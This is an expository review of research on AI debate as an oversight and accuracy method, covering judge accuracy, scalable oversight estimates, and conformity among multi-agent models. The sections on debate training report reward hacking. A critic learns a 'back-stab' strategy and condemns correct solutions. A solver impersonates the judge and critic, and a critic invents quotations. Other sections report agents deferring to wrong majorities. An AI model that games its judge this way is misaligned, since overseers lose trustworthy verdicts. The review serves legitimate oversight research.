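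In a trial on 100 grade-school maths questions, some of the debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate rewarded honesty more than any alternative tested, and consultancy rewarded it less than scoring a model on whether it agreed with an unaided judge. The trial used only one judge, the small model GPT-4o-mini, so it is more useful as an example of how the measure works than as evidence for this ranking.

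### When everyone sees the same material

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included maths, logic, science and questions about images, the debaters had no extra information. The debaters were all Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

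Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but its results against direct answering were much weaker. It helped when the judge couldn't see the article, though less than showing the judge the article did. When the judge had the same information as the debaters and was somewhat weaker than them, debate helped little or not at all. Changing the number of turns, choosing the most persuasive of several drafts or giving the judge worked examples made little difference.

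Kenton and colleagues suggest that their judges may have lacked practice at weighing two opposed arguments, because developers train and test models mostly on direct questions. Training a model specifically to judge debates might therefore help.

The results were more encouraging when the models chose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, a consultant who had chosen wrongly was as likely to be believed as one who had chosen correctly. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge was slightly less accurate if that answer was correct but much more accurate if it was wrong. This could be a good tradeoff for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

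When everyone sees the same question and Gemini 1.5 Pro fills every role, the runs test self-improvement rather than oversight, because the judge could have thought of either debater's arguments itself. The fair comparison would then be a vote over an equal number of answers, as in debate for accuracy. Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a hidden text and found no gain over direct answering, but Kenton and colleagues point out that the judge was the same model as the debaters. In the story experiments, the judge was weaker even when it was the same model, because the text was hidden from it.

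### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. In their proposer-critic format, one model proposed a solution and another copy of that model acted as the critic, which was free to agree. Both argued for their positions over two rounds before the weaker judge labeled the solution. In the consultancy runs, the proposer argued alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

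The researchers scored the judge's labels by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each label, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with how many of the solutions that deserve the label receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, and it penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 82% for correct solutions but zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

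| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone, debater / judge (%) | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checks for itself, consultancy → debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |
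| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairings. The differences in the last two could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so having more text does not fully explain debate's advantage there.

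The gap in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain why debate helped in some pairings and not in others. The debater's solve rate was 8.5 points higher than the judge's in the first pairing, where debate helped, and 8.7 points higher in the gpt-oss pairing, where it didn't. Being better at checking than at solving isn't enough either, since that was true of all the debaters, including those in the two pairings where debate failed.

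Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions instead. First, the critic must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution. In the two failed pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it had nothing to add. Second, the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. The table's last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself. The judges in the failed pairings did this much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what the participants had said.

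In the successful pairings, debate mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. To expose a wrong solution, a critic might point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge can test that input without solving the whole problem.

Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict. In 94 to 99% of cases, the judge gave the same verdict after seeing only the solution and the critic's opening position as it did after a full debate. This fits poorly with the theory that a judge needs many exchanges to narrow a dispute, although most of these disputes may have been simple enough to settle in one step. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, which the experiment did not include.

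The two conditions are best read as a hypothesis. The experiment had only five pairings. Both conditions held in three and both failed in the other two, so the results can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairings also had the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking the conditions before relying on debate, but measuring whether the critic beats the judge requires problems with known answers. On tasks without known answers, where oversight matters most, a developer would have to assume that the conditions carry over.

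A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online discussion of this kind of experiment, objected that the format is just a grader with extra scaffolding. The respondent conceded that the debate was not adversarial. The lack of opposition limits what the gains imply for safety. A critic that honestly reports its opinion can improve a judge's labels, but the purpose of opposition is to give a model that might otherwise mislead the judge an incentive to be honest.

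### People improve more reliably than models

Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns of up to 100 words. Each human judge answered before and after reading a debate.

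The researchers balanced the judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, a judge who believed that supersonic airliners never existed would probably also believe that American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. A debate about the policy could correct the specific belief, and perhaps the general one.

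Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a change unlikely to be due to chance. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. To test whether what people had learned carried over, some of them answered a question about a related subtopic after the debate. They scored 58.4%, but there were too few of them for this to be significantly better than guessing.

The improvement is more certain than the final accuracy. The percentages match 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after it among 92 people. At that sample size, 57.6% has a standard error of about five points, so it isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, and some of its rise could be a drift back towards 50%. The consultancy group started near 50%, so we can't use it to estimate how large such a drift would be.

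Model judges started from a much higher level. These are the scores of judges that had received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Two other small open models also lost accuracy. After reading two persuasive cases, Gemma did no better than chance, although it had answered many of the questions correctly without them. Consultancy was no better than debate for Claude Sonnet 4, lowering its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

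Carro and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the judge models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so the debaters could teach them little. In the story experiments, the judge couldn't have known the answer and had much more to gain. The second is that debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 to benefit, while Gemma may be too weak to evaluate its arguments. But the gap was presumably largest for human judges, who did benefit, so its size can't be the whole explanation.

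To make the judge models more like mistaken people, the researchers told some of them to hold false beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt asked the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. The scores may reflect how each model resolved these conflicting instructions as much as how well it judged the arguments.

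This difference between people and models matters for the original proposal, in which a model trained on human verdicts would judge most debates. If people benefit from a debate and the model that replaces them doesn't, training will reward the wrong behaviour. But the evidence here comes from ordinary models that judge alone and weren't trained on human verdicts.

### Whether the benefit grows with ability

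For debate to remain useful as oversight, stronger debaters should make the judge more accurate, or at least no less accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament among 20 debaters, made by combining four language models with different methods for choosing or refining arguments. They rated each debater by how often it won, as chess players are rated. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a high rating.

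In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, and the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. This may be because the models were already good at defending correct answers and had more room to improve at deception. This judge believed consultants very readily, so the contrast with debate needed to be tested with a better judge.

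Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran such a test in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a judge whose stated probabilities matched how often it was right, then trained debaters to win the debates it judged. The questions were again about hidden stories. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, while none of the consultancy baselines showed a significant benefit. The exploitable judge therefore can't explain the whole difference between debate and consultancy.

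Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts across a range of tasks, though the effect was smaller than in the story experiments.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared judges of different strengths as well. They used Elo ratings, the system from chess, in which a judge with rating *J* facing debaters with rating *D* wins with probability

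1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, more generally capable models were better judges. Debaters' ratings stayed flat, which the researchers expected because a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. Two other tests gave similar results, and a fourth showed little change for judges or debaters.

The researchers then estimated how well oversight would work in steps, with each trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which would supervise the next. Across a general gap of 400 Elo points, debate had an estimated 51.7% chance of success, compared with 9% to 14% for three other oversight games, such as finding a hidden backdoor in a program. But a judge choosing between two answers can win half the time by guessing, so debate's lead is weaker evidence of an advantage than it seems. The estimates also fell when the supervised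 system was stronger, and the researchers assumed that the debaters really oppose each other.

### Training debaters to win

In most of these experiments, researchers told existing models to debate, so the debaters had no training in exploiting the judge. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to exploit a judge's faults, so that its reward rises while its work gets worse.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, so training could improve only the arguments. In two later experiments, the first debater wrote its own solution and the second criticised it. Since developers can drop the debate after training, the most important result is how many of the solutions are correct.

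Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on hard competition maths problems. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each solution was valid. The researchers compared debates of two lengths with two ways of training a solver alone. In one, the judge rewarded the solver without hearing a critic. In the other, the reward came from the known answers, which should set an upper limit on performance.

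Solutions became more accurate under every method. With the weak judge, the final accuracy of both forms of debate was between that of training without a critic and that of training on known answers. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was the judge instead, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could recognise almost all correct solutions from the start.

After about 50 training steps of the longer debate, however, the weak judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to agree in its first message and attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this the back-stab strategy. They blame the rules, which reward the critic only for a rejection and give it the last word.

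Solutions could improve even as the verdicts got worse because the training compares several solutions to the same problem. A correct solution that the judge usually rejects still gets a higher reward than a wrong one that it rejects more often. Debate can therefore be useful for training, at least for a while, without making the judge more accurate. It would be risky to use the same verdicts to decide whether a particular answer is safe to act on.

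The evidence is preliminary. The plots come from one training run of each method, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the solver without a critic. They also limited each message to 768 tokens, which makes the problems harder for the model. Google DeepMind researchers think the limit was necessary because the model could already solve most of the problems.

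The same researchers got a more favourable result in a larger experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a selective American maths competition. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts provide the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, slightly more than the larger model could at first, but the larger model soon overtook it.

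The same model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Known answers were used only to measure results, except in a separate run that used them as the reward.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
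|---|---|
| Judge reads only Alice's solution | 72.6 |
| Judge also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7 |
| Known answers | 77.3 |

Debate's lead of 2.1 points is about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on known answers. After the peak, without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With Bob, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice kept her accuracy. This difference is more important than the 2.1-point lead because developers who lack known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

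Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, and about 90% of her solutions included them by the time training was 30% complete. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob as an opponent, Alice stopped impersonating the judge but still took shortcuts.

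Bob also found weaknesses in the judge. He sometimes pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and he did so early in training but rarely by the end. Before the researchers limited him to 150 words, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. They conclude that players trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The drawback of the word limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

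Rebuttals helped only when the judge was very weak. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began inventing quotations from Alice and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, the verdicts stayed more reliable and she was nearly as accurate as with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

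In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. With or without Bob, Alice learned during training to ignore the instruction, because it was easier to win with correct solutions. The researchers consider this a mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to.

Debate training used a learning rate four times lower than the training it was compared with, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower training could by itself delay reward hacking, so the critic may not account for all of the delay. The statistics also treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the small lead in peak accuracy look more certain than it is. Finally, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. If Bob exposed a flawed step,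 the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong. Debate is supposed to help the judge by reducing a dispute to one small point, and this setup removes some of that benefit.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate against a fixed critic was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) found the opposite, using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair of solution and criticism.

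The researchers could then imitate different amounts of training by selecting from these texts. If they rank *N* solutions from worst to best by the judge's score and keep the best of *n* random draws, the chance of keeping the solution in position *r* is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being drawn in one draw and an 18% chance in ten. Selecting criticisms that lower the score simulates training a critic.

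On the programming and proof problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone increased their chance of winning but made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the most damaging criticisms made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks, though the method might miss small benefits because such strict selection leaves few texts to average over. On the formal proofs, giving the solver more tokens to think with worked better than debate.

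The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment selected solutions separately for each problem, so its solver couldn't learn a trick that fools the judge on every problem, as Alice did by impersonating the judge. A fixed critic may be good enough against mild optimization but fail once the solver has had thousands of attempts to find its weaknesses.

Training a critic to be both truthful and persuasive also proved difficult. In a separate test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues gave the critic, Bob, solutions from a fixed model and used the known answers to reward it. Bob learned well when it had to say whether each solution was correct, but improved only slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

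## Whether agreement among models shows that they are right

Debate for accuracy is meant to end in agreement. Du and colleagues use a "consensus prompt" to show each agent the other agents' answers, and they want the agents to arrive at "a single common answer". Debate for oversight relies instead on disagreement, which a weak judge can use to decide which claim to check.

How much a shared answer is worth as evidence depends on how the agents came to share it.

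### What independence adds

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%.

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and always err together, their majority is also right only 70% of the time. Independence makes a larger difference when all three agree. Independent agents are unanimous on 37% of the questions (34.3% right and 2.7% wrong), so 92.7% of their unanimous answers are right. Agents that err together are unanimous on every question and still right only 70% of the time. Someone who sees three matching answers can't tell whether the agents err independently or together.

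Real models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models label the same 1,000 items and measured how often they erred together. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, *k* models are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of those shared mistakes consisted of finding a contradiction where the reference label had none.

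When several models get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, which makes the error look like a consensus. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

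Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly reported link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The errors of more accurate models were also more correlated, so agreement may become weaker evidence of independent judgment as models improve. Ding (2026) likewise found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models from different providers shared confident errors more often than chance would explain.

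Two other comparisons support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why school pupils had gone wrong in maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement among the models was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human reference labels was only 0.52 to 0.60. Those labels are themselves interpretations, but the result shows that models can agree on a diagnosis that differs from the human one.

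### One exchange removes most of the dissent

All of these models answered separately. Once agents read one another's answers, their agreement becomes harder still to interpret.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether 600 programs were correct. Other models had written the programs as solutions to standard programming problems, and Shu ran each one through a full set of tests to establish the right verdict. The seven models first judged every program alone. In three further rounds, each model saw the other six models' verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and judged again. Because the models revise their verdicts after reading one another's, they are agents in a debate for accuracy, even though their task is to judge.

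The following results cover the 291 programs for which all seven agents gave a readable verdict in every round:

| | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts (%) | 39.5 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Votes of 4 to 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual verdicts changed (%) | – | 11.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Majority right (%) | 91.8 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

After one exchange, unanimity rose by 56 percentage points, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The majority verdict changed from wrong to right on two programs and never from right to wrong.

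The remaining errors became harder to spot. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one agent dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the agents were unanimous on all of them.

Dissent alone was a weak warning of error in these 291 programs, although Shu treats the lost dissent as a lost warning signal. The majority was wrong on 9% of the 176 programs where the agents were split and 7% of the 115 where they were unanimous. A close vote was a much better warning. Across all 600 programs, the majority was right 65.3% of the time when the first vote was 4 to 3, and 85.5% of the time otherwise.

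Most of the close votes are missing from the 291 programs. Shu dropped a program as soon as any agent's response lacked a readable verdict, which happened mainly with contested programs. Of the 277 programs dropped in the first exchange, 31.1% had started with a vote of 4 to 3, compared with 3.7% of the 323 that remained. Comparing all 600 programs before the debate with only the remaining ones afterwards would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points, so Shu follows the same programs throughout.

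One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so the effect doesn't depend on that model. But the cases were fairly easy, and the experiment gives little evidence about the hardest ones. A smaller test on 141 maths problems gave a similar result, with unanimity rising from 73.8% to 97.2% and unanimous errors from one to seven.

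### How much of the convergence is conformity

In the first exchange, agents changed their verdict 270 times on the 323 programs that remained after that round, and 96.3% of those changes joined the majority of the peers the agent had just read. This is not strong evidence of conformity. There are only two possible verdicts, so a dissenter that changes its verdict always joins the majority, even if it changed because it noticed its own mistake.

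Shu therefore repeated the first exchange with parts of the debate removed. These are the results for the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version:

| What each agent received | Unanimous verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the program (first verdicts) | 43.2 |
| A request to take a second careful look | 83.6 |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2 |
| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6 |
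| The peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9 |

About 80% of the rise in unanimity after a debate also appeared when the agents took a second look at their answers without communicating. Seeing their peers' real verdicts added six points, and seeing the reasons added another 4.3. The gain from seeing reasons is probably real but small, though the 400-character excerpts left the agents little room to persuade each other.

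The random verdicts carried no information about the program, yet 89.5% of the agents that changed their verdict moved towards the random majority. Shu concludes that random labels steer the agents. The test does not clearly show this, because each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct". At least four of an agent's six peers therefore approved the program about 92% of the time, so an agent that had only become more lenient on a second look would usually have moved towards the majority too.

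Some agents deferred to the majority. One had found a real bug but withdrew its objection because "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control with five copies of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed when a copy reconsidered alone. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the copy saw the others' answers without their reasons. The 29.3% figure is a better estimate of conformity than the total number of changes, but it still includes some random variation. The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On another test, 8.8% of answers changed after a neutral request to answer again, and 16.7% after a request to reconsider.

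### Why some experiments find much more yielding than others

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B then switched to the wrong answer on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. Llama's questions came in a different format, which may explain part of its higher rate.

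How often an agent changed its answer also depended on the number of opponents and on whether the agent could see its own earlier answer. A single peer changed an agent's answer at most 10% of the time. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer, the rate for Qwen3.5-4B rose from 8% to 89%. Agents seem to stick to an earlier answer they can see, so the same model can appear to yield easily in one experiment and rarely in another.

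Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity. To name the capital, a model has to work out that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain, which nobody in the transcript mentions. In three of the four models, agents that had just answered "Rome" still showed clear traces of Spain. When the earlier answer was hidden, agents in all four models showed them. So an agent can change its answer without losing the information behind the old one. This doesn't mean that it secretly rejects the majority's answer, since a model could work out the country from the question whatever it was about to say.

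Qian found that models rarely changed their answers in debate. Committees of two or three models discussed political and social questions that have no correct answer. When told to seek common ground, members strongly agreed with a peer's message in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the committee. When told to test each position hard, they did so in 9.5% to 19.3%. Yet in debates between two members, they switched answers in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Over whole debates, 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones.

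Several features of this experiment made members unlikely to change their answers. They already agreed much of the time, so they often had nothing to concede. They could see their initial answers, and each message came from one peer rather than a united group. The questions were also matters of opinion, so peers had no calculation errors to point out. More forceful opposition made little difference. When Qian privately told one member to oppose the other's conclusion, the other switched its answer 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. But when a member strongly agreed with a peer's objection, it changed its answer in 55% to 100% of cases, although there were at most 20 such cases per committee.

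The results of Qian and Shu are also closer than they look, because one counts individual answers and the other counts unanimous groups. In Shu's first exchange, only about one verdict in eight changed, but this reduced the number of split votes from 176 to 14, because a single dissenter is enough to prevent unanimity among seven agents.

Models also differ in how readily they change their verdicts. On the same programs in Shu's experiment, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The seven models' ranking by how often they changed was almost the same when their peers' verdicts were random. Like Du and colleagues, Bertalanič and Fortuna trace much of the agents' sycophancy, or tendency to agree, to training on human preferences. That would explain why agents yield to one another, but not why models trained in broadly similar ways differ so much.

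### Whether correct answers win

Yielding is harmless, and even useful, if agents mostly yield to correct answers. There is good evidence that they often do. Across the 23 models that Ferreira and colleagues tested, 7.6% of agents' answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong.

Hao and colleagues also found that agents adopting a peer's answer made more corrections (349) than new errors (295). Nearly half of the agents that kept a wrong answer on reconsideration had no correct peer. When a correct peer was available, wrong agents switched to the right answer more often than correct agents switched to a wrong one, by about nine percentage points after adjusting for how many peers backed each agent. But the group gained nothing overall, because compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' full reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made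 it wrong on another 107.

In a further test, Hao and colleagues chose how many of an agent's four peers were right:

| Correct peers out of four | Agent right afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 61.2 |
| 3 | 89.2 |

Agents seem to respond more to the balance of opinion than to the presence of a correct answer. One correct peer raised accuracy by only 8.4 points, while a second added another 47.2. If agents followed the best argument, the first correct peer should have helped a great deal.

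*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested teams of three agents on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and a spy may do either. The agents first assigned a role to every character, then argued about one character at a time and revised their answers. Agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, but those that began in a wrong majority seldom recovered. Gemini-2.5-flash did so in 34.4% of cases, and in one team the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so in only 3.6%.

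Still, debate raised the share of four-character puzzles solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3%, and of eight-character puzzles from 3.3% to 36.0%. Recoveries from a wrong majority were rare but had the strongest association with final accuracy. The gains are among the largest reported for debate, but it isn't clear that the other agents caused them. The first answers covered the whole puzzle at once, whereas the debate took the agents through it one character at a time. An agent working through the same steps alone might also have improved a great deal, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

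The 3.6% figure describes agents that were wrong from the start, along with most of their group, and stayed wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly cites it as a sign that agents abandon correct judgments to join the majority. Two other experiments address the separate question of how often correct agents give way.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured it in ordinary debates among copies of Qwen3-8B. Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges read a debate and then discuss it with one another, so the judges' discussion was itself a debate for accuracy. The researchers again gave judges true or false beliefs, this time to set up some panels where most judges held a true belief and others where most held a false one.

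| Group | Correct minority gives way (%) | Wrong minority gives way (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, grade-school maths | 43.3 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, harder maths | 51.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 22.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, common misconceptions | 41.7 | 79.3 |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Three judges on varied models | 18.7 | 25.8 |
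| Seven judges on varied models | 11.1 | 27.8 |

Among the copies of Qwen, wrong minorities switched to the majority's answer more often than correct ones did on every test. Among the copies of Claude, correct minorities switched more often, even though they had been slightly more confident than the wrong ones.

The difference may lie in where the beliefs came from. An agent that has solved a maths problem correctly usually has working that its peers can follow. Carro and colleagues' judges got their true and false beliefs from similar instructions and could not consult an outside source, so a correct judge had less of an advantage. The judges with false beliefs may also have held on to them more firmly.

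Carro and colleagues suggest that their result could challenge Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result is loosely connected to that claim, because a judge on these panels could see that it was outnumbered, whereas debate for oversight has two opposing debaters, neither of whom may change sides.

Varied panels did better than panels of copies, but the difference was too large to put down to chance only when the panels had seven judges, not three. The varied judges also played different characters, so the mix of models may not have been the cause. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge varied panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

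Requiring panels of three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time when they were free to differ and 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree. Discussion didn't improve human judges' accuracy either, which was 63.0% after they read the debate and 62.2% after they talked it over.

Making agents more stubborn in general would also make them reject good corrections. Hao and colleagues discouraged agents from adopting peers' answers, whether right or wrong. Agents then switched less often to both right and wrong answers, and accuracy did not measurably improve. *Group Perspective Matters* instead trains agents to choose which peers to consult and how to respond. On grade-school maths, correct minorities then gave way 12.5% of the time, down from 43.3%, while wrong minorities gave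 way 84.2% of the time, up from 65.2%. Agents can therefore learn to yield more selectively, at least on questions with known answers to train on.

### Resistance to persuasion as a sign of confidence

Du and colleagues suggest that a model's resistance to persuasion reveals its confidence. If so, debate would be useful even when it doesn't improve the answer. But the measure works only if everything else that affects how easily a model is persuaded stays the same.

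Qwen3.5-4B tended to keep its answer when others disagreed, but hiding one earlier answer was enough to make it tend to switch. Some of Shu's agents also changed their answers far more readily than others on the same programs. A fair test would therefore compare a model only with itself, using the same prompt and the same number of opponents.

Agents resist persuasion most when every copy has given the same answer, so counting how many of the first answers match gives much the same information as trying to persuade the agents, with less computation.

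Neither method can distinguish confidence from correctness. Du and colleagues report debates in which the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Ding collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and maths questions, with 50 samples for each question a participant tested. Ding found that agreement among a model's answers to the same question is a useful sign of correctness only under some conditions, and that the most advanced models were overconfident.

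### Recording votes before the discussion

Since disagreement disappears so quickly, anyone who wants to use it should save each agent's answer before the agents read one another's work or reconsider their own. This takes almost no extra work. Limiting the debate to one round doesn't help much, because most of the disagreement is gone by the end of that round.

Outside checks also work best on these first votes. Shu tested this by running each program on a fixed fifth of its tests and letting the result replace one agent's vote. With seven votes, this can change the outcome only when the vote is 4 to 3, because a majority of five or more still has at least four votes after one is replaced.

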